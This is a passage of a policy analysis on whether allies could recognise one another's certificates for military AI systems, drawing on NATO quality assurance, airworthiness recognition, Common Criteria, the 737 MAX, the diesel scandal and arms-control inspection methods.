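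Here B recognises A's monitoring of whether the supplier meets the contract's quality requirements. If the contract required separate tests over forest, A's representative could check that the supplier had carried them out properly, but would not decide whether the resulting error rate was acceptable to B. The procedure explicitly excludes any product certification, such as a certificate of airworthiness, and acceptance of the product.

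Each state vets its own quality authority. It must define the training its representatives need and ensure they are competent, and further action should follow if a representative is unfamiliar with the supplier's technology. Under the procedure, other allies do not examine the authority before relying on it. They can give feedback after each job, and their national representatives on a NATO working group can take up disputes. This may be enough for checking welds or version records, where many states have experienced staff. It is riskier for AI, because a representative who knows little about machine learning could follow the procedure faithfully and still miss a badly chosen set of test images.

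The supplier remains responsible for delivering what the contract requires. A's government is not liable if B later finds a defect, but it must help to investigate. States can also limit their participation. The United States and some other members ratified the agreement with reservations, according to *246.406 Foreign governments* (2026), part of the US defence procurement rules (DFARS).

Coverage is broad but incomplete. In March 2025, NATO's list of national contacts recorded no response on ratification from Albania or North Macedonia, and "future implementation" for Montenegro. Partners outside the alliance may adopt the standards but cannot claim the mutual service. Ukraine, for example, adopted the agreement as a national military standard in October 2025. NATO recommends that members use the same procedure in separate agreements with these partners.

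The buyer's right of access to the supplier has become less explicit. NATO's *AQAP-4107* (2018) gave the buying state a right to visit the supplier and allowed the host government to accompany it. The 2025 edition requires the buyer to notify the host government of any visit but no longer includes a general right to visit. B should therefore write its right of access into the contract, as AQAP-2070 advises.

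### How military airworthiness authorities recognise one another

Military aviation offers a closer model for recognising a certifying body. A state's military airworthiness authority certifies aircraft types and approves the organisations that design, build and maintain them. The European Defence Agency's *EMAD R* (2025) recommends a 13-step process for one authority to examine another.

The authority being examined first answers a long set of questions based on international civil aviation guidance. Questions about its legal powers, organisation and staff are compulsory. The partners add questions about inspection, production or aircraft certification if they need them. Examiners from the other state study the answers and supporting evidence, then visit to check them. The examiners should be independent, trained in auditing and cleared to see the relevant material. If the authority falls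 short on a point, they can ask for more evidence, accept the difference or add a check of their own.

The agreed process takes three or four days because the examiners do not judge whether the other state's technical certification code is adequate. The European Defence Agency says that judging this would take months. Omitting it is a reasonable compromise in aviation, where engineers have refined the codes over decades, but allies have no comparable code for military AI. Examiners who checked only that A's certifiers followed their own rules could approve a body whose rules allowed misleading error rates.

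Recognising an authority does not automatically allow a partner to use its certificates, so the partners also list the aircraft and the types of document that each will accept. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2026), for instance, accepts documents from the US Navy's and US Air Force's airworthiness authorities for the F-35 only. Allies could limit AI certificates in the same way, accepting A's certificates for software that identifies vehicles but not for software that plans operations.

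The United Kingdom has one of the wider recognition networks. By August 2026 it recognised military regulators in 13 countries, according to the UK Military Aviation Authority's *MAA Recognised Military Airworthiness Regulators* (2026). The US Army, Navy and Air Force have separate entries, each covering aircraft certification and maintenance organisations. Norway's entry covers maintenance and technician licensing but not aircraft certification. Each recognition also applies in only one direction. Portugal recognises the British authority, but the British authority has not examined Portugal's because it has no current need to.

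American authorities recognise foreign ones as well. Canada's Department of National Defence reports in *Annex B* (2016) that a US council of the three services' authorities has recognised its airworthiness programme. NATO has also recognised the Canadian and British programmes under its own airworthiness policy. A joint examination on behalf of many users, the cheapest option in the arithmetic above, therefore has at least a partial precedent.

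Each state still makes the final judgement itself. In the UK, for example, recognition does not let teams use a foreign regulator's work "without further analysis" (UK Military Aviation Authority, *MAA Recognition*). The British team responsible for the aircraft still has to understand that work and deal with any differences that create a risk. A recognised authority takes on no liability when another state relies on its certificates.

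Even this limited recognition has practical uses. According to a presentation published by the IET (2013), recognition between the British and French authorities helped the two countries pool spare parts for the A400M transport aircraft. The UK Military Aviation Authority has listed seven aircraft types, including the Chinook, Typhoon and F-35, whose British teams can draw on its recognition work.

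The rules for keeping recognition up to date would transfer well to AI. A recognised authority must tell its partners about significant changes to its regulations, key staff or status, including its independence from the defence ministry or procurement organisation. It must also report a significant loss of qualified staff. Under a similar rule for AI certifiers, the Pentagon would have had to tell its partners when it halved its test office in May 2025. The agency recommends a full review about every four years. A state can suspend recognition or withdraw at any time by writing to its partner.

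### The Common Criteria arrangement as first designed

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement went further by agreeing to recognise certificates for particular products. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer states what its product should protect against. A licensed laboratory then evaluates those claims by a common method, and a national certifying body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

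The standard originally had seven assurance levels. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product resists every attack. Members agreed to recognise certificates up to level 4, according to a Spanish government account (2007). *Announcements*, published by NIAP, the body that runs the US scheme, gave the same limit. A state that needed deeper scrutiny could insist on its own evaluation.

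The Common Criteria arrangement grew quickly. Six European states joined on 23 May 2000, according to NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000). Under the arrangement's text, a member could issue certificates, use those of other members, or do both. If military AI certification followed the same design, an ally without a test laboratory could still use other allies' certificates and have a say in the common requirements.

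Common Criteria members vetted a new certifying body more closely than airworthiness authorities do. Under their procedures (Common Criteria, 2004), a team of certifiers, each with at least two years' experience, followed the body's work in a "shadow certification". The team read the body's rules in advance and then spent two weeks on site. For AI, watching A's certifiers handle a real case would reveal more than a questionnaire, because the visitors could see whether A's certifiers challenged a suspiciously good result or just copied it into their report.

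The standard also let users write a "protection profile", a shared set of security requirements for a type of product. Allies could write a similar profile for vehicle recognition that specifies the vehicle types, terrains and acceptable error rates. Every developer would then have to meet the same requirements, and B could compare A's module with a rival product.

But members could refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with their laws or other obligations, particularly if the product would protect classified information. Many military AI systems handle classified information, so an AI agreement with the same exception might leave out the systems that matter most to allies. Each state could also decide for itself whether a certified product was suitable for its own networks. A new arrangement replaced this one in 2014 and narrowed what members recognise, as BSI, Germany's cybersecurity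 agency, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

### What allies have tried with AI

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States have tested the technical side of sharing AI under AUKUS, their security partnership. In April 2023 they used drones and ground vehicles together at Upavon in southern England to find and track military targets. Teams from the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them while the drones were in flight. The British government described both steps as world firsts.

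The trial showed that one state's model could run on another's equipment, which B would need in order to use A's module. But retraining in flight leaves no time for ordinary recertification. Certifiers would need either very fast tests or an agreed limit on how much the model may change before the aircraft lands. The British announcement did not give error rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new versions were better in all conditions.

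A later AUKUS trial in South Australia exposed robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack. Joint trials like these can produce test data that all the partners trust, because their own staff saw how the system performed. They are less useful for a state that did not attend, unless the partners agree to share the results.

The AI Partnership for Defense includes more countries. The Pentagon launched it in 2020 with 12 partners, including Israel, Japan, South Korea and several NATO members, and others joined later. It gives officials a place to compare their policies and methods for adopting AI responsibly, and could help them agree on a common way to test a system. Members do not have to accept each other's test results.

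In 2021, Stanley-Lockman argued that testing was an important but underrepresented part of military AI cooperation. One proposal was to set up working groups under existing US test agreements to turn ethical principles into tests and to document where data and models came from. States could also sell one another time at their test sites, which would be quicker than building joint ones. Allies would have more reason to trust a system that performed predictably at an unfamiliar site. However, Australia and New Zealand were the only Indo-Pacific states that had test agreements with the US, so Japan and South Korea would have needed new ones.

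None of these arrangements commits an ally to accept another's certificate for a military AI system, and NATO's goal that allies accept one another's certification standards is voluntary.

Civil accreditation could supply part of what is missing. National accreditors already examine one another, so a buyer in one country can rely on a laboratory that an accreditor in another has approved. In 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) would go further by making certification and assurance the "unifying layer" for civil AI rules. Its plan for standards bodies and international organisations places this step after work on developing AI standards faster.

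Allies could use the civil network to check whether A's laboratory trains its staff, controls its software versions and investigates its mistakes. But civil accreditors would not normally have clearance to examine secret test results or the images used in the tests. Defence ministries would have to clear some accreditors or send their own specialists to examine that material.

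## What makes mutual recognition fail?

Mutual recognition exposes every ally to the mistakes of certifiers it does not control. Suppose each of NATO's 32 members has a 5% chance of having a lax certifying body, and that one body's failings make another's no more or less likely. The chance that at least one body is lax is then

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%

and under full recognition every ally would accept that body's certificates. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. B's own exposure depends on whose systems it uses. If B relies on certificates from five allies, there is about a 23% chance that at least one of those five certifiers is lax.

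Real certifiers would not be independent, because allies fight the same wars, face similar budget pressures and may use the same test methods. Suppose that in nine years out of ten each body has a 2% chance of being lax, but in the tenth year a war makes every ministry hurry and the chance rises to 32%. The average is still 5%, and the chance that at least one body is lax in a given year falls from 81% to about 53%. But in the bad year about ten bodies would be lax at the same time. In the extreme case, where all the bodies are sound or lax together, the chance of any laxity is only 5%, but no sound certifier would be left to notice it.

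The calculation also leaves out how suppliers behave. A company with branches in several allied countries could apply wherever the checks were easiest, so a lax certifier might issue far more than its share of certificates.

### Why Common Criteria members narrowed their arrangement

Members of the Common Criteria arrangement had agreed to accept one another's product security certificates up to assurance level 4. In September 2012, their management committee proposed that members write more protection profiles together and recognise certificates not based on these profiles only up to level 2. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), all members agreed that joint profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable, but two objected to the lower limit. The new arrangement of September 2014 included the limit despite their objections. BSI notes that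 members still recognise certificates issued before that date.

The committee's statement does not explain what went wrong, but practitioners offered reasons. A presentation at CARDIS (2012), a smart card research conference, suggested that level 4 did not mean quite the same thing for a smart card as for a larger product. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, the head of a German evaluation laboratory, wrote that some states had apparently concluded they could not trust others' certificates at the old levels. He also disliked the remedy, arguing that no checklist could be detailed enough to replace an evaluator's judgement. This was the opinion of one practitioner, whose business was evaluation.

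Incentives probably made the differences worse. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) points out that the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, and so has reason to pick a lenient one. Governments can revoke a laboratory's licence, but the researchers knew of no case where one had. Strict laboratories complained to them of losing business.

Sellers advertised the Ingenico i3300, a payment terminal, as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. But an attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried customers' PINs unencrypted. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banking association that ran the scheme called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", and few shopkeepers would have noticed the difference. Allied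 buyers could likewise mistake a "NATO-tested" system for a certified one.

Other members had little chance of spotting weak evaluations of properly certified products. Patel (2026), a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory, explains in *SoK* that the laboratory's full technical report stays unpublished. Outsiders see the manufacturer's security claims and a summary, so they cannot tell from the certificate which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly. For example, evaluators can easily test how a device responds to incoming connections, because they control the other machine. Testing the connections the device starts itself may require improvised tools, but both tests appear as a pass.

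The 2014 revision removed many of the certificates that members had reason to doubt, but it made deeper scrutiny more expensive for buyers who needed it. As atsec (2012) warned, a customer who requires an evaluation outside the arrangement has to pay for all of it, because the manufacturer cannot spread the expense across many countries. The revision also left national differences in place. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports that 46% of its survey participants still saw a lack of mutual recognition among the countries where they sold products. The United States kept certified products on its list for two years, while other countries kept them for five.

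### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on one another for longer, and a failure there killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed in March 2019. The FAA (2021) identified two of the design's safety issues: MCAS relied on a single sensor, and it could command the nose down repeatedly. One faulty sensor could therefore force the crew to counteract MCAS again and again.

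After the second crash, the FAA invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The resulting report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate this way, and the reviewers did not consider it unsafe if the authority supervises the work properly. But the FAA's oversight office had too few specialists, some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

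Boeing also modified MCAS during certification. It had designed the software for certain high-speed turns, but the new version also acted at low speeds, where it was much more aggressive. The safety assessments did not consistently reflect this change. The final crew manual left out information about MCAS that had been in the draft, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully know what the software did.

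Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's findings when they approved the 737 Max for their own airlines. If the FAA did not understand MCAS, they could not have learned of the problem from its paperwork. Even with two weeks of direct access to Boeing's records, the joint team found them so extensive and fragmented that it struggled to assess whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. The FAA's standing probably discouraged questions too. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the findings as a blow to the agency's long-established primacy. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to pilots' procedures, and the aircraft kept flying worldwide for more than four months.

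Partners acted more independently after the second crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then reviewed the flight controls itself, including through test flights and simulator sessions, instead of accepting the FAA's judgement that the redesigned aircraft was safe. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA followed in January 2021, with some requirements of its own. For example, EASA expressly allowed crews to disable a false stall warning that could distract them.

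EASA could do this because it had experienced engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing could not sell to European airlines without its approval. A small ally that buys A's module has neither advantage. The joint team also warned more broadly that as systems become more complex, regulators cannot foresee every interaction, so a product can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. That warning would also apply to AI certificates.

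### European car approvals and the diesel scandal

In the European Union, a manufacturer can sell a new car model in every member state once one national authority approves it. Manufacturers could choose which authority to approach and which testing body to use. A parliamentary inquiry, cited in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), found that the authorities and testing bodies did only the minimum checks and earned significant revenue from fees. Most tests took place in the manufacturers' own laboratories, where engineers could practise many times before the official run.

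In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American emissions rules. The company admitted that 11 million diesel cars worldwide contained software that could detect a laboratory test. The software ran the full emissions controls only during the test. National authorities in Europe then retested cars from many manufacturers and found that almost all recent diesel models exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, some by more than ten times.

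The European Commission's research centre had already reported a significant gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2011, and work on a road test began that year. But the national authorities that had approved the cars did not investigate. The campaign group Transport & Environment summarised parliamentary hearings with the German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities, and reported that none had checked cars outside the narrow approval test or enforced the 2007 ban on such software.

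Mutual recognition gave European states little reason to test cars that another state had approved. A state that did so would have paid for the tests itself, while drivers across Europe would have benefited. The regulator that exposed Volkswagen did not recognise European approvals and had its own rules to enforce. If allies all accepted one another's AI certificates, they would lose this kind of outside check unless at least one kept doing its own tests.

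The most effective fix was a better emissions test, which the EU required new models to pass on public roads from 2017. By November 2018, 463 diesel vehicle types on sale in Germany had met a road limit of 168 mg/km. Diesel cars approved under the two previous standards had averaged about 800 and 450 mg/km. Manufacturers may still tune cars to the road test's conditions, which exclude very cold weather and aggressive driving.

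A regulation adopted in 2018 gave the European Commission power to test cars, suspend or withdraw national approvals, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Authorities from two other member states may examine how a national authority supervises its testing bodies. According to EUbusiness, manufacturers must also provide access to their cars' software protocols, which would help an investigator look for hidden test modes.

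The reform requires few national checks. Each state must test at least one car for every 40,000 registered each year, but only a fifth of those tests have to cover exhaust emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands, with about 455,000 registrations in 2016, would have to test 11 cars, three of them for emissions. The Commission planned to test another 40 to 50 models a year itself.

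Political interests also limited the reform. Parliament's inquiry committee had supported an independent European agency to oversee approvals, according to Transport & Environment's *Dieselgate inquiry backs establishment of EU testing regulator*, but the regulation left approvals with national authorities. In Greens/EFA's *New rules will ensure greater transparency in car industry* (2018), a Green member of Parliament accused Germany and other states of resisting changes to protect their carmakers. The charge was partisan, but by early 2019 no member state had fined a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules. The reform did allow the Commission to act where a state would not, whereas NATO has no body with similar powers over its members.

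### Ammunition that meets the standard but does not work together

NATO has had ammunition standards for decades, but allies do not all apply them the same way. Reuters reported in October 2023 that 14 members had reserved the right to deviate from the alliance's standard for 155 mm artillery shells.

Such differences caused problems for artillery crews in Ukraine. ISC Defence Intelligence's *60,000 Untested Combinations*, which draws on articles by a US Army adviser and in the magazine *European Security & Defence*, reports that Ukraine was using 17 types of 155 mm howitzer and nearly 50 models of high-explosive shell. That allows up to about 850 pairings, before counting different fuzes and propelling charges. NATO's reference tables had no data on any system fielded after the mid-1990s. Some components that the tables listed as interchangeable gave shells different speeds, so crews could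 not rely on their usual aiming calculations.

In one case, Ukrainian troops could not use an American device to programme another ally's fuzes because the device's software did not include that type of fuze. Both products still met the relevant NATO standard, so each manufacturer could have held a valid certificate.

NATO's standards specialists had documented for about thirty years that the ammunition data was out of date and that testing could not keep up with the variety of systems, according to ISC Defence Intelligence. There was still no central source of data on how one ally's shells performed in another's guns. As a quick remedy, Ukrainian crews fired two or three test shots with an unfamiliar shell and used the results to estimate where later ones would land. NATO began work on a digital database of tested combinations, aiming to finish by the end of 2025, but there was no public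 confirmation by March 2026 that it was ready.

NATO withdrew its 120 mm tank ammunition standard in 2016 because a modern round could fit an older barrel and still create dangerous pressure when fired. Testers now have to clear each pairing of round and barrel. The state that developed the weapon normally holds the results, so other users must ask that state for them.

### What is harder with military AI

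The most common problem may be that systems are used outside the conditions they were certified for. If B's troops are about to enter a forest, their commander could decide that a module certified only for desert is better than none. That decision might be right, but the certificate provides no evidence either way, and staff further from the decision may see only that the module is certified.

A certificate for one part of a system can also create false confidence in the rest. Murdoch and colleagues describe an IBM security device whose hardware had earned the highest rating under a US standard. The evaluation did not cover the software that banks used on it, and researchers found a way to make that software reveal secret keys. Similarly, a certificate for A's module would not cover B's radio, display or operators.

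Mutual recognition also would not resolve Lynch's example of two allied models that send a commander contradictory reports, because both certificates could be accurate for the imagery each state tested. *NATO sees a governance race in military AI*, published by Developments Today, reports that Lynch expects the next three years to determine whether NATO can set common rules in time.

Updates create another problem. Patel observes that when the manufacturer of a certified security product fixes a flaw, users must either install the fix and leave the certified version behind, or keep the certified version with its known weakness. No one is responsible for tracking how far products in use have drifted from the version the laboratory examined.

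Military AI could drift much faster. If A updates its module every two weeks and certification takes six weeks, the newest certified version will always be about three updates old. For security products built from several certified layers, the German and Dutch certification bodies already require the oldest certificate to be re-evaluated every 18 months, according to *Chain of trust* (2024). A would release 39 versions in that time.

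B can use the digital fingerprint on the certificate to detect a change only if it holds the software file. If the model runs on A's servers and B receives only the answers, A could replace the model without B noticing, perhaps with good intentions. An agreement would need to require A to label every answer with the model version, and B would have to trust the label or check it by keeping a set of test images to send at random times.

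Export interests could distort both approvals and rejections. A certificate accepted by 32 states would be worth far more to A's industry than a national one, which gives A's government a stronger reason to approve a doubtful module. But B may have a competing product and reject a sound module from A to protect its own manufacturer. Other allies would struggle to tell a genuine safety objection from protectionism unless B published its test results or showed them to a neutral ally.

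Finally, rejecting an ally's certificate strains diplomatic relations. B may depend on A for air defence, intelligence or spare parts, and its ministers would face the diplomatic consequences immediately, whereas the harm from a faulty module may never happen. Judging by the European record, this reluctance can be strong even among states with courts and a common regulator to settle disputes. B might quietly stop using the module instead, which would protect its own troops but leave the other allies unaware of the fault.

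### Would the usual repairs have worked?

Four measures could reduce these risks. Partners could examine a certifying body (peer assessment) or repeat some of its tests (sample retesting). A safeguard clause would let a state suspend recognition, and limits by risk level would exclude the most dangerous uses. The comparison below is a judgement of how each measure would have performed in the four cases.

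| Case | Peer assessment | Sample retesting | Safeguard clause | Limits by risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Some help: new certifying bodies already went through it, but doubts about depth remained | Good, though a full second evaluation is slow and expensive | Some help: members could already refuse certificates for products protecting classified information | Similar to the 2014 repair, which limited the depth of evaluation that members accept |
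| 737 MAX | Good: visitors could have found the staff shortages and the pressure on Boeing's employees | Good only if the testers knew about MCAS and simulated a faulty sensor | Worked after the second crash, too late for the victims | Good: partners could have insisted on their own review of any new automatic flight control |
| Diesel cars | Some help: visitors could have seen that authorities did only the minimum | Good on the road, useless in the laboratory | Little help until someone had measured road emissions | Little help: officials treated the cars as routine products |
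| Ammunition | Little help: the faults lay in combinations, not in one certifying body | Good: a few trial shots revealed differences | Little help to an army that urgently needed shells | Some help: testers could clear the most dangerous pairings first |

Peer assessment makes a lax certifier less likely, but considerable risk would remain. If it reduced each body's chance of being lax from 5% to 2% in the opening calculation, the chance that at least one of the 32 was lax would fall from 81% to 48%. Reducing the number of bodies that issue certificates would also help. Common Criteria had 17 such bodies in 2021, and other members only used the certificates. With 17 bodies and a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one being lax is 58%.

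Retesting would catch a careless certifier more reliably than a single faulty certificate. US regulators repeat 15% of the emissions tests that car manufacturers submit. If allies retested the same share of AI certificates at random, and a lax body had issued ten faulty ones, the chance of selecting at least one would be

1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

For one faulty certificate, it would be only 15%. The second test must also differ from the first. Volkswagen's cars would have passed the laboratory test every time, and a module trained on the test images would likewise keep passing its test. Allies should therefore use images that A has never seen, preferably from the places where they expect to fly.

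A safeguard clause needs a trigger that makes it politically usable. The recertification rule for A's module, which suspends a use after ten errors in 200 checked labels, could serve as one. B's ministers would not have to accuse A of poor work, because both states would have agreed on the threshold in advance. The rule would not catch rare but catastrophic errors, so B would still need the right to suspend recognition after a single serious incident.

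Limits on recognition by risk level should apply to each use of a module, because the same module can count parked lorries or help select targets. Allies could accept A's certificate outright for counting lorries but require their own tests for selecting targets. They would also need a rule for moving a module from one use to another. Otherwise it could enter service under the lenient rule and gradually become part of targeting, much as Boeing extended MCAS to a situation it had not originally designed it for.

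Retesting is easiest for an ally that has the system. B can run A's module on its own forest images without seeing A's secret records. C can't run the module because its commander receives only the marked-up video. Unless B lends C the module, C's testers would have to go to A's laboratory or B's airfield, and neither state has to let them in without a prior agreement.

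## Could allies inspect one another's AI systems?

An inspection regime would give C the right of entry it lacks. Inspectors from outside state A could visit A's laboratory or B's airfield, read records, question staff and run the module themselves. The inspection team might be from C alone, several allies or a NATO body. No public evidence indicates that any allies have agreed on such a regime for military AI. The closest guides are arms control inspections, NATO's evaluations of military units, and recent research on how states could verify agreements about AI.

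### What inspectors could examine

A's laboratory and the drones in service offer five main kinds of evidence.

| What inspectors examine | What they could learn | What A would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Design records | Why A's developers chose the model's structure and confidence threshold, and which hazards they considered | How the module works, which a rival manufacturer could copy |
| Training-data documentation | Which terrains, seasons and vehicle types the images cover, and who labelled them | Where A's aircraft and satellites collect images, and how sharp those images are |
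| Test logs | Whether A reported every run, and how often the module failed in each condition | A list of the module's weaknesses |
| A rerun of tests on the inspectors' own images | Whether the module performs as certified on images A has never seen | The module's response to any image the inspectors choose |
| The software on drones in service | Whether it is the version that A certified | Which version each drone carries |

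Records are the easiest evidence to examine, but A writes them. Inspectors can partly make up for this by comparing records that different people or machines produced. If A's test log lists 12 runs of the module in March but the laboratory's computers recorded 20, A has to explain the other eight. Inspectors could also question A's testers separately about a run that went badly and compare their answers.

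A rerun gives stronger evidence. Suppose A has certified that the module misses 5% of vehicles in open desert, and the inspectors bring images of 400 separate vehicles. They should expect about 20 misses. If the certified rate is correct, more than 30 misses would occur by chance only about once in 100 such tests, so 35 would justify a closer look. The inspectors' images might be harder than A's, though, so that result would not prove that A had cheated.

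Both sides expose secrets in a rerun. C's images may show where its aircraft fly, and if A kept the images, it could train the module's next version on them, making them useless as a test. C, in turn, could map the module's blind spots. With enough images and detailed answers, C's engineers could train a copy of the module on its outputs. A could reduce that risk by limiting the number of images and releasing only totals, such as 23 misses in 400.

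### Checking the fielded version with hashes

The digital fingerprint on A's certificate would be a cryptographic hash. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a completely different one. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or about 10⁷⁷, so nobody could realistically find a second file with a given hash by trial and error.

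When the certification tests end, A and the inspectors each compute the hash of the tested software and sign the result. Months later, an inspector at B's airfield copies the software from a drone, computes its hash on the inspector's own computer and compares it with the signed hash. If the hashes match, the drone carries the certified file. If they differ, the inspector knows that something has changed but can't tell from the hash what changed or whether it matters.

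This check costs A very little secrecy, because nobody can work backwards from a hash to the software. It still has several weaknesses:

- The file may not be the whole system. If the confidence threshold is in a separate settings file, B could change it without altering the module's hash. The hash should therefore cover the model, the surrounding code and the settings together.
- A drone that reports its own hash could report a false one. Inspectors need to read the drone's storage with their own equipment or rely on a security chip that checks the software before it runs.
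- B may have to convert the model to run on a different processor. The converted file has a new hash even if it labels almost every image the same way, so someone has to test and register it separately.
- A could prepare two different files with the same hash, submit one for testing and field the other. This is easier than matching an existing hash, though with SHA-256 it would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts by trial and error. Researchers have found such pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so an agreement should exclude them.

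Hashes can also expose later edits to test logs. A could give the inspectors a hash of its log on the day it finishes testing. If A later deleted a run, the log would no longer match that hash. A can also prove that a single record belongs to the log without revealing the rest. To do this, it hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For a log of 1,024 records, A would show the inspectors the record they asked for and ten other hashes, which is enough to recompute the final one. But the inspectors could not use these hashes to detect a run that A left out of the log from the start.

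### Transparency and security

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to the need for monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to assure others that it is complying without endangering its own security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information that helps a state monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

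In simple terms, let v be the least access that would expose a violation, and s the most access a state can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

v ≤ s

For tanks, v can be quite low, because inspectors can count the tanks in a depot without learning how thick their armour is. For A's module, v is much closer to s, because inspectors need to know where the module fails, which an enemy would also want to know.

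Iraq's experience after 1991 shows that a state can reasonably fear that inspections will be used for spying. UN inspectors spent years looking for its chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq had been hiding weapons programmes, and it accused the inspectors of spying. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

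The trade-off is weaker between allies. If C's inspectors learn that the module fails in heavy rain, C has good reason to warn its own troops but no reason to use the flaw to attack A's troops. A would still have reason to be cautious.

Allies compete for arms sales, sometimes bitterly. In 2021 Australia cancelled a contract for 12 French submarines and planned instead to acquire nuclear-powered ones with American and British help. An inspector whose country makes a rival module would learn a great deal from A's design records.

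Allies also spy on one another. In 2013 the German government said it had information that US intelligence might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Training images are especially sensitive because they show what A's satellites can see and which places interest A. Some may have come from another state on condition that A not pass them on, and A could not then show those images to C.

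A 2026 book by Vaynman on adversaries at times of domestic political uncertainty helps explain why some arms control agreements have intrusive verification and others very little. States that had relied on informal understandings tended to make lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception took the calculated risk of intensive verification. If allies behave similarly, they may not ask for inspections until they have begun to distrust one another, when access will be harder to negotiate.

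### Managed access and secure test rooms

Managed access lets inspectors enter a site while their hosts protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows hosts to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They can also let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not break the treaty.

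Two NATO members have practised inspections designed to protect military secrets. From 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, studied how inspectors could verify that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how it was built. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway acting as the nuclear state and British staff as the inspectors. The two countries also developed an "information barrier", a detector that measures radiation inside a closed container and uses a light to show inspectors whether the object passes, without showing them the measurements.

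Allies could build a similar barrier for A's module. A and C would agree on a computer with no network connection and place it in a room that both sides guard. A would load the module, C would load its images, and a short program that both had read would compare the module's labels with C's answers. The computer would release only the error counts for each condition and the module's hash. Staff from both sides would then watch the storage drives being destroyed. This would keep the model's weights hidden from C and C's images hidden from A.

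The computer itself is the weak point. C would worry that A had altered a computer it supplied to report good scores, and A would worry that one supplied by C contained a hidden copying device. They could buy several identical machines, choose one at random for the test and let specialists take another apart. Even if nobody has tampered with the computer, faults are hard to correct when it releases only totals. If the module missed 60 vehicles out of 400, A would want to see some of the images it got wrong, so the agreement should let C release a few that it does not need to keep secret.

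### What research on verifying AI agreements adds

Recent research has mostly addressed how rival states, rather than allies, could check one another's largest AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Its plan has to establish that a state described its declared models truthfully, that those models meet the agreed rules, and that the state is not secretly using other chips.

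The researchers propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as the chips' power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to evade all six to cheat without being caught.

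Most of the technical layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 expert interviews, and warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

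This plan does not cover A's module, because a model that only recognises vehicles may need few chips. Monitoring large data centres would not reveal a hidden version of it, and a small team could keep a secret more easily than a large one. But allies checking a certificate have an easier task than rivals who suspect a secret programme. They only need to identify the model on B's drone and confirm what A has said about it, rather than find every model A has trained.

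Baker and colleagues also suggest small "trusted clusters", groups of computers that both sides can physically secure, for analysing sensitive models and data. The secure test room would be a modest version of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that physical inspection can often replace the ideal technical check where that check is not yet feasible. This suits allies particularly well, because those that already share bases and train together should find it easier than rivals would to grant physical access.

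### How many systems would inspectors need to check?

Inspectors can't examine every system in depth. Suppose A has certified 50 AI systems, 5 of which have a serious deficiency, such as missing test results. If inspectors choose 10 systems at random, the chance that all 10 come from the 45 sound ones is

(45/50) × (44/49) × … × (36/41) ≈ 31%

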